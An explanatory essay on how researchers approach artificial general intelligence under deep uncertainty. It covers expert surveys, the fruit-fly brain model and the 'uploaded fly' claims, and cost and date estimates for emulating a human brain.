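# Approaches to building artificial general intelligence when no one knows how to build it

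## The problem and the four strategies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which handles one task or family of tasks, such as image recognition or voice transcription (*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, 2024). The boundary is not sharp. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go, but *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) counts it as narrow because it learned by playing millions of games against itself and cannot apply that skill in another field.

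General intelligence was the original aim of AI research. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) traces the field to a 1955 conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nobody has yet produced a description that the field accepts. Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), recounts that the early general projects failed and most researchers turned to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s. It then describes how a small group took up the old aim again between about 2004 and 2007, adding the word "general" to distinguish their work. The group did not agree on what to build or how to build it.

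### Why definitions differ

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is decades away are often looking at the same systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to definitions that measure different things. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare it with a well-educated adult on ten abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, so excellence at familiar tasks counts for little. Aguilera Briones applied these and other definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and only the performance-based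 kind supported it. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may meet definitions that those systems failed.

A precise score can still be disputed. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues weight each of their ten abilities at 10%, define AGI as 100%, and score GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that retains nothing from one session to the next loses only ten points, though it may not be generally intelligent at all. The objection matters less for the 100% threshold, which still requires memory, than for intermediate scores, which may not show how far a system is from AGI.

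Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between descriptions that sound similar. Commercial interest makes the problem worse, because many definitions come from the companies that build the systems. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), each company's definition becomes tied to the features of its own model.

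There is no agreed way to recognise success. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much time and equipment each side gets. Nor does anyone know in what respects a machine has to resemble a person. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which works by comparable processes, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well by any process; a machine could have one without the other. The design is also in dispute. Sarma and colleagues think the central disagreement in forecasting is whether larger versions of today's systems will suffice or AGI needs something fundamentally new.

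### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that relates actions to consequences, the probabilities to put into that model, or which consequences to consider and how much each matters. This definition comes from the DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire faces ordinary risk, which is easier to handle. He does not know which houses will burn, but he and his competitors can use records to agree roughly how many will.

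AGI research meets every part of that definition. For example, there is no accepted model of how better brain scans would lead to a thinking machine. On the probabilities, Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Language models drafted most of that report and the researchers checked it, so it is better read as a summary of the debate than as new evidence. Even people who agreed on the probabilities could disagree about how much danger to accept for how much benefit. The usual method of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total therefore lacks reliable inputs, though other methods don't require agreed probabilities.

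### Four strategies

One strategy is to copy the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The strategy appeals to people because it seems to avoid the need for a theory of intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that the organisers of a 2006 conference asked when science would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Half of the 89 people who answered chose a hundred years or more, or never. Supporters of emulation reject the premise of that question because they assume that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it. But in *Four Paths to AI*, Connell and Livingston (2007) observe that it is hard to tell which details are relevant without a theory, and that aeroplanes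 need neither feathers nor flapping. If engineers leave out something essential, the machine will not work and they will have no theory to help them find out why.

Another strategy puts the theory first. Researchers define a general system mathematically, prove theorems about it, and then build it. A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms in which a machine can check every step. It covers every case that meets its assumptions, not just the cases somebody tested, which matters a great deal if the first failure could be catastrophic. The strategy assumes that people can state the right theorems and prove them in time. Stating them may be harder than proving them. A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and if the specification is wrong, even a flawless proof offers no protection. The theorem may also apply to a machine that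 nobody can build, or someone else may build a different machine before the proof is finished.

Most engineers would instead build something plausible, see where it fails and change it. Wang describes several ways to do this with a general system: develop separate functions and then connect them, design the whole architecture before its modules, or start from a single core technique and extend it. Each assumes that partial designs give informative feedback. Builders can tell which changes help if a half-finished system already does some of what the finished one will do, but if intelligence appears only when the last part is in place, a good design two steps from completion looks like a failure. A dead end can also look like progress for years. Connell and Livingston raise this problem about projects that keep adding knowledge or computing power, asking whether anyone can tell from the early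 gains if performance will level off too low. The feedback also has to arrive before the system does harm, which is easy to arrange with a weak system but much harder with a strong one.

Another strategy is to work on narrower systems instead of general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature because any AGI would depend on intermediate capabilities that need work first. The paper describes its argument as "anti-shortcut", not anti-AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the goal itself because human intelligence is not truly general and imitating it is too limited an ambition. As an alternative to AGI, this strategy assumes that narrower systems deliver enough of what people want. That may be true for someone who wants a treatment for one disease, but even a thousand specialist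 programs may never amount to a machine that can take up any job unprepared. One laboratory's choice to do narrower work also doesn't stop another from building a general system.

### What experts thought in 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches might contribute the most to "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human is.) The online questionnaire went to four groups: 88 participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 111 participants of two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most-cited living authors in AI. Of these 549 people 170 replied, or 31%, with rates that ran from 65% in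 the AGI group down to 10% in the Greek one. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These are the answers that bear most on the four strategies:

| Approach | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
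| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |

No approach won over half of the respondents, even though they could choose more than one, and almost a third included a method that nobody had yet thought of among their choices. The groups differed most on whole brain emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and 0% of the most-cited authors. Only 29 of those authors replied, so the 0% is imprecise, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the small sample. The AGI group consisted of people already committed to general systems, at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who thought the idea confused may have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer and called the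 questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for a reply and got three, too few to show whether the sample was biased.

They also say that the particular options matter little, since the question served partly to make people think before they gave dates. The survey is therefore a poor guide to which approach is best, but better evidence that experts disagreed.

Since then the large language model has pulled far ahead. It is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to be useful. It combines neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, none of which reached 40% in the earlier survey. Wang remarks that many people now treat "AGI" and "language model" as the same thing. In early 2025, however, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of researchers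 with 475 respondents, and TechSpot reports that 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current models with more computing power and data would lead to AGI. The survey predates the strongest current models, and about two thirds of respondents worked in universities, according to The Decoder, so the companies that do most of the scaling had little representation. Teun van der Weij noted on the forum LessWrong that 77% of respondents ranked systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit above the direct pursuit of AGI, which gives some support to narrower work.

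### Two earlier classifications

Wang sorts projects by what they copy from human intelligence. Some copy the structure of the brain. Others copy behaviour, as in Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and Wang puts ChatGPT in this group. Some aim to solve hard problems, like IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo, while others try to reproduce a set of functions such as learning, reasoning and perception. Projects of this last kind typically build a cognitive architecture, a fixed design of memories, learning methods and reasoning methods that are meant to produce intelligent behaviour together. The most abstract projects look for a principle of rational action. One example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. Wang's main claim is that the best way to reach one of these aims is usually a bad way to reach the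 others. If so, two groups can both make progress "towards AGI" while their work diverges.

Connell and Livingston distinguish the four strategies by what a researcher believes is missing. Those who want a "silver bullet" think that most of the technology exists and only one mechanism is missing, perhaps a better logic or a body, but they may have chosen the wrong mechanism. Believers in "core values" look for a central organising principle, such as emotion or self-awareness, and a bad choice undermines everything built on it. Believers in "emergence" think they have the right ingredients but need more of them. Connell and Livingston grant that this sometimes works, as with the chess machine Deep Blue, which owed most of its strength to deep search, but they also see a good deal of unreasoned faith in this strategy. "Emulation" means copying a working example first and trying to understand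 it later.

The two schemes agree about copying the brain but little else. In 2007, Connell and Livingston classed neural networks as emulation because the networks resemble brains, but making them ever larger fits their description of emergence much better. Neither scheme has a class for proving a system safe, or for deciding not to build a general system at all. The four strategies group approaches differently, by what to do while the theory is missing. Under this grouping, silver bullets, core values and emergence are mostly different hunches about what to build and test first.

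### Questions to put to each case

It is hard to compare a brain scan with a theorem, but the same questions apply to the projects that produce them. What does the project assume, especially about the step nobody has managed yet? What would show that it is failing? If its supporters can explain away every setback, they have no reason to stop, and under deep uncertainty a project is worth more if its failure would be visible. What resources does it need, including the people and computers it takes from the alternatives?

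The time a route takes matters separately from its cost, because a sound route that needs fifty years may be useless if a worse one needs ten. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the forecast uses criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. A plan that in 2020 seemed likely to finish well before the forecast date may no longer do so.

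The last question is what could go wrong. A failed attempt can waste money or leave behind an unsafe machine that people only partly understand. Success is also risky. Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents gave, on average, a 31% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity in the long run.

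## Emulating the brain of a fruit fly

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is the best test so far of whether engineers can copy a brain without first understanding it. Nobody expects a copied fly to be generally intelligent, but the real fly's brain is a manageable size. It has about 140,000 neurons, enough for the fly to navigate, court and learn, and researchers have mapped all of it.

### From a living brain to a working model

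*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a sequence that starts with a living animal. Researchers record its neural activity, either with electrodes or by calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope. Recordings alone show which neurons are active together. To find out what depends on a particular neuron, researchers also use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off. Modellers can use some of these measurements to set a model's parameters and hold back the rest to test it.

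The next step is to map the wiring, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system that shows every neuron and every synapse (a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another). The corrections for the first complete fly brain took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The images show where the synapses are but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly each one acts.

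Modellers then choose equations for the neurons and fit them to the wiring and the recordings. Finally, they connect the model to a robotic or simulated body, so that its outputs affect its sensory inputs. Errors in the behaviour suggest what to measure next.

To count as an emulation, the finished model has to reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The language model is likely to fail on questions the diary doesn't cover because a diary contains far too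 little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

The definition of emulation doesn't specify a level of detail. Nobody knows which level is right, and a crude model could count as an emulation at a low level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as something to be measured separately.

### A model with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, skipped most of the recording stage. They took the wiring from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female's brain with about 50 million synaptic connections, and modelled 127,400 neurons that all follow the same rule. Input pushes a neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back to its resting value when the input stops. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. This is the leaky integrate-and-fire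 model, one of the simplest that is still biologically plausible. Two equations describe each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Whenever a neuron fires, g also jumps by an amount w in every neuron it connects to.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | Voltage across the neuron's membrane | Varies |
| V₀ | Resting voltage, also the voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
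| Threshold | Voltage at which the neuron fires | −45 mV |
| T | Time constant of the voltage: a larger T means a slower response | 20 ms |
| g | Combined effect of recent input | Varies |
| τ | Time constant with which that input fades | 5 ms |
| w | Jump in g when a connected neuron fires | ±0.275 mV × number of synapses |

According to the first equation, the voltage always moves towards V₀ + g. Without input, g is zero, so the voltage returns to rest. The second equation makes each input fade. Suppose one spike arrives through 100 excitatory synapses. It raises g by 27.5 mV, but g fades much faster than the voltage can follow, so the voltage climbs only about 4 mV of the 7 mV needed to reach the threshold. A second spike 5 ms later takes it over the threshold. A signal takes 1.8 ms to reach the next neuron, and a neuron that has just fired cannot respond for 2.2 ms.

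The sign of w depends on the chemical a neuron releases. Earlier researchers had trained software to predict this chemical at each synapse from the microscope images. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, Shiu and colleagues made the neuron inhibitory, so that its spikes lower the voltage of the neurons it reaches. They made all the others excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 mV, the one free parameter in the model. They chose this value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum. This calibration roughly sets the strength of the feeding response, but does not determine which neurons produce it.

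### What the model predicted about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the feeding tube on its head. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment, the rostrum, so the experimenters could compare MN9's activity in the model with visible movement in real flies. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired. To check that this depended on the real wiring, they shuffled the connection weights at random and repeated the test. MN9 responded strongly in every run with the real weights, but in only one of 100 shuffled runs.

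Shiu and colleagues then activated the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time, and silenced each in separate runs that simulated the taste of sugar. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can make MN9 fire. MN9 also needs 14 of these for its normal response. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and trigger the movement. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them trigger the movement. Five of the ten are necessary for the movement in real flies, and silencing three of those five had a clear effect in the model.

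Predictions that nobody had tested before are stronger evidence. Taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e were thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, they suppressed feeding except when the sugar signal was strong. When experimenters activated these neurons with light in live flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar. Bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response even to strong sugar, as in the model. Of the six neurons the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, five proved necessary when the experimenters silenced them.

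Grooming was a more independent test because the model's one free parameter had been set on feeding. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons there detect movement. When Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of these neurons in the model, members of every cell type already known to form the grooming circuit became active. Two groups of the sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell in that circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses, so one would expect from the counts alone that both would activate it. In the model only the first group did so strongly, and calcium imaging in live flies showed the same result. The second group probably also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but Shiu and colleagues had tested this explanation only in the model.

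The model's failures seem to come from its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so inhibitory neurons often have nothing to inhibit. As a result, the model missed a cell type that probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed a type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Some of the model's successes depend on a guess that glutamate inhibits neurons, though in flies it can also excite them. When glutamate was made excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

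### Where the 95% comes from

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems, wrote that this model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" (reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*). Futurism reported this as 95% accuracy on the motor behaviour of "the simulated fly". The 2024 model had no simulated body, and Shiu and colleagues report that 91%, not 95%, of its 164 testable predictions agreed with experiment.

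The 95% most likely comes from one part of that work. The experimenters used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and noted whether the rostrum moved at all. They compared the results with whether MN9 fired in the model:

| | Rostrum moved | Rostrum did not move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

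That makes 101 correct out of 106, or 95%. But only 14 of the 106 types produced any movement, so always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%. The better evidence is that ten of the eleven predictions of movement were right. Excluding this screen, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84%, which is probably the fairest single figure and a good result for a model this simple. That figure mostly measures whether the model correctly predicts that a given neuron responds to a stimulus or affects one reflex, not how accurately it reproduces a fly's behaviour over time. Shiu and colleagues warn that even the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

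### The "uploaded" fly

*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced on 8 March that Eon Systems, the company Andregg runs, had used the model to control a simulated body. He said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". This is the same figure as for the model without a body, and neither his announcement nor the company's technical account describes measuring the embodied fly's behaviour.

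That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), appeared two days later and is much more careful. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation with 87 joints. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 ms, and then the software reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Two steer, another sets walking speed, and others trigger grooming. MN9 triggers feeding. The body then moves for 15 ms, which changes its sensory input, and the loop repeats.

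The descending neurons send commands to controllers that move the legs. Developers had already trained these controllers to imitate the movements of real flies. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon's engineers used only a few signals and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They also added a published model of the fly's visual system, but describe its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour.

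*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that Eon simulated none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. These neurons turn commands into coordinated steps. A short script (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could produce much the same video. Andregg answered that uploading has levels. The critics replied that by this standard the 2024 model was already a partial upload before anyone gave it a body.

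Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected the wiring of a worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that a random network might also walk if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon connected its model, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was any better because the company had not published the specifics. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code in March for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the new part that connects it to the body.

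The criticism applies most strongly to walking. For feeding, the 2024 simulations with shuffled wiring showed that the real wiring matters, at least for whether sugar activates MN9. A similar test of the embodied fly, with shuffled wiring and the same controllers, would show how much the brain model contributes to its other behaviors. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work and co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, is now Eon's head of engineering. He conceded to The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

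### The male connectome and its demonstrations

In September 2026, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus, with Google and others, published the finished connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, which supplies some of what Eon lacked. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* gives the neuron count as 166,700. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the senses through the brain to the motor neurons, but they still have to work out how the motor neurons drive the muscles.

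Within days people had posted videos of the "fly brain" playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked for the source code and concluded that most of the demonstrations he could trace did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that he had overtrained it on one track and that it made little use of what it "saw". Other developers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own weights by the methods used to train artificial networks. Mineault writes that in those cases "the connectome is beside the point". If the trained part can learn the task from almost any input, we learn very little about the fly from its success. He still welcomes the public interest and thinks some of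 the experiments may lead to real science.

None of the developers seems to have published a direct reply. The closest are two studies with proper controls. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in one of them, networks with the fly's wiring beat rewired versions on two artificial cognitive tasks. The rewiring kept each neuron's number of connections but changed its partners, so the advantage must have come from the pattern of connections. The other study found no consistent advantage on a different computing task. These results are evidence about whether fly wiring is a useful design for artificial networks, which would be brain-inspired AI rather than emulation, since a network could do well on such tasks without behaving anything like a fly.

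### Why the worm is still unsolved

No one has yet faithfully emulated the whole of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which should have been much easier than the fruit fly. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built from this wiring now reproduce specific behaviours in simulated bodies.

One reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out much of what the worm's neurons do. Most of them have voltages that vary smoothly instead of spiking, so a modeller needs to know how each cell responds across a range of inputs and cannot substitute a simple threshold. Signals also travel outside the synapses, as when a neuron releases neuropeptides that drift to cells it is not connected to. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the worm's anatomy alone was a poor guide to how activity spread between neurons.

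More recordings would help, but watching a nervous system is often not enough to determine a model's parameters, because different parameter values can produce the same activity. Researchers would have to stimulate or silence individual neurons and measure the effect on the others. Optogenetics has made it feasible to do this systematically for the whole worm, and there are proposals to do so. The field is also very small, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation, according to an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues.

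Small size may even make a nervous system harder to model. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that each neuron in a very small nervous system is a specialist, so a modeller has to get every one right, while larger brains have more interchangeable neurons and depend more on the wiring between them. If so, the simple fly model may work better than the history of modelling the worm suggests. Another commenter objected that brains tolerate random errors much better than systematic ones. A tiny dose of LSD changes the behaviour of an entire human brain, and a model that leaves out one important signalling pathway might work well until it meets a situation in which that pathway matters. Neither commenter had data on how far either argument applies to the fly.

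### What is missing

The most serious gap for general intelligence is learning. The connections in the 2024 model have fixed strengths, and Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. A convincing test, which nobody has done, would be to teach a living fly to prefer an unfamiliar smell, map its brain, and see whether the copy has the same preference. Flies are also easier to model without learning, because their wiring varies little between individuals and accounts for much of their behaviour. Mineault contrasts this with the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a much larger part. There has been some progress on modelling learning in single circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined the wiring of part of the hindbrain with other measurements to model how the circuit learns.

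The model also lacks neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A real fly reacts differently to sugar depending on whether it has just eaten, but the model does not simulate hunger, so it reacts the same way every time. Neuromodulation is hard to add because measurements of neuromodulators across a whole brain are even scarcer than measurements of electrical activity.

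According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Calcium imaging covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but it is too slow to separate individual spikes reliably. Modellers very rarely have both the activity and the wiring of the same animal, so they usually have to combine one individual's connectome with recordings from others. Google's researchers and their partners have released a preliminary dataset with both for one larval zebrafish. The gap between mapping and recording is likely to widen in larger brains, because mapping is improving faster. Emulating a mammal will probably require inferring how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and there is no reliable method for that yet.

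## Emulating a human brain: cost, dates and the case for waiting

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. In 2007, neuroscientists, computer scientists and scanning specialists met in Oxford to work out what it would take to copy one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, that researchers still use as a starting point.

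### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If synchronised oscillations matter for thought, for example, a correct model of the neurons will oscillate whether or not anybody knows why. But Sandberg and Bostrom also say that engineers need some functional understanding to decide which data to collect and to recognise whether the model is working.

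The plan also requires the brain to have a level of detail below which nothing affects behaviour. Computers have such a level, so an engineer can emulate an old machine by reproducing its bits and ignoring the electric currents underneath. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so a model has to include them all. Nobody knows whether the brain is more like the computer or the fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

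They describe eleven levels, from broad functional modules (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that the right level was between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9. These are the estimates for running one human brain in real time:

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year when $1 million buys the processing |
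| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

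The earlier dates assume that processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, the trend for supercomputers at the time. The later ones assume 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers. A budget of $1 billion brings the dates forward by 11 or 19 years, depending on the trend, which puts level 5 between 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough.

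The level 4 figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second seems to be ten times too low. It is based on 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per connection and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. On the projected trends, a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years. Choosing the wrong level matters much more, since going from level 4 to level 6 adds 25 to 45 years.

### Data as the main limit

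Sandberg and Bostrom expected a lack of computing power and of money for large scanning facilities to hold emulation back. They thought computers in 2008 were already powerful enough to emulate a honeybee, with its 950,000 neurons, at a fairly coarse level. Eighteen years later nobody has emulated a honeybee, and the best fly model still cannot learn. Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, far more than the worm's 302. Schons led the project behind the 2025 assessment by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Sandberg has praised as an update of his roadmap. They think progress has been slow because modellers lack the measurements to set their models' parameters.

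The shortage is much worse for people than for flies. Researchers can now record about a million neurons in a mouse some 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain whose wiring has been mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of the neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes before compression.

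The claim that emulation needs no theory is therefore only partly true. Engineers may not need a theory of intelligence, but they need a theory of neurons good enough to infer what a cell does from its shape and chemistry, because they will never record most of the cells in a human brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that scientists can develop such a theory from dead tissue. He argues that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, and that scientists will have to observe it in living brains with nanoscale probes that do not yet exist. Newer methods weaken his argument, since microscopes can now identify some of the molecules at a synapse as well as its shape. They help less with learning, because imaging that destroys the tissue captures each synapse only once and cannot track how it changes over hours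 or days.

### What a human connectome would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. The table shows what various prices would mean for 86 billion neurons:

| Price per neuron | Where the price comes from | Human connectome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $16,500 | First worm connectome | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, for rodents | $86 trillion |
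| $100 | Recent work on small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.16 | Schons's extrapolation with automated proofreading | $100 billion |
| $0.012 | Price needed for a $1 billion project | $1 billion |

For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron has to fall from $100 to about 1.2 cents, a factor of 8,600. The price fell by a factor of 165 in the roughly forty years after the first worm connectome. At that rate, reaching 1.2 cents would take about another 70 years. Even $100 is an optimistic starting figure, because mammalian neurons are larger and have many more branches. A proofreader takes 20 to 30 minutes on a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more on a mouse neuron.

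There are good reasons to expect faster progress than that. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of verified neurons so that it can reject a proposed join between two fragments if the result doesn't look like a real cell. That would reduce the rodent proofreading cost from $1,000 to $12.50 per neuron. To map a mouse connectome for under $1 billion, the total cost must be about $10 per neuron, so the field is close to that target. Other researchers are trying to make tracing easier. They swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, and label each neuron with its own combination of proteins as a colour code.

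Imaging a human brain would be expensive even if proofreading were free. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so at those prices the imaging alone would cost $240–360 billion. Schons's estimate, based on cheaper methods, is about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones, once the microscopes are paid for.

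### Dates with wide margins

These are Schons's estimates for complete emulations, including the recordings and the modelling:

| | Brain with under a million neurons | Mouse | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | About $100 million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Date | In 3 to 8 years | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| If things go badly | No figure given | Ten times the cost, ten years later | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

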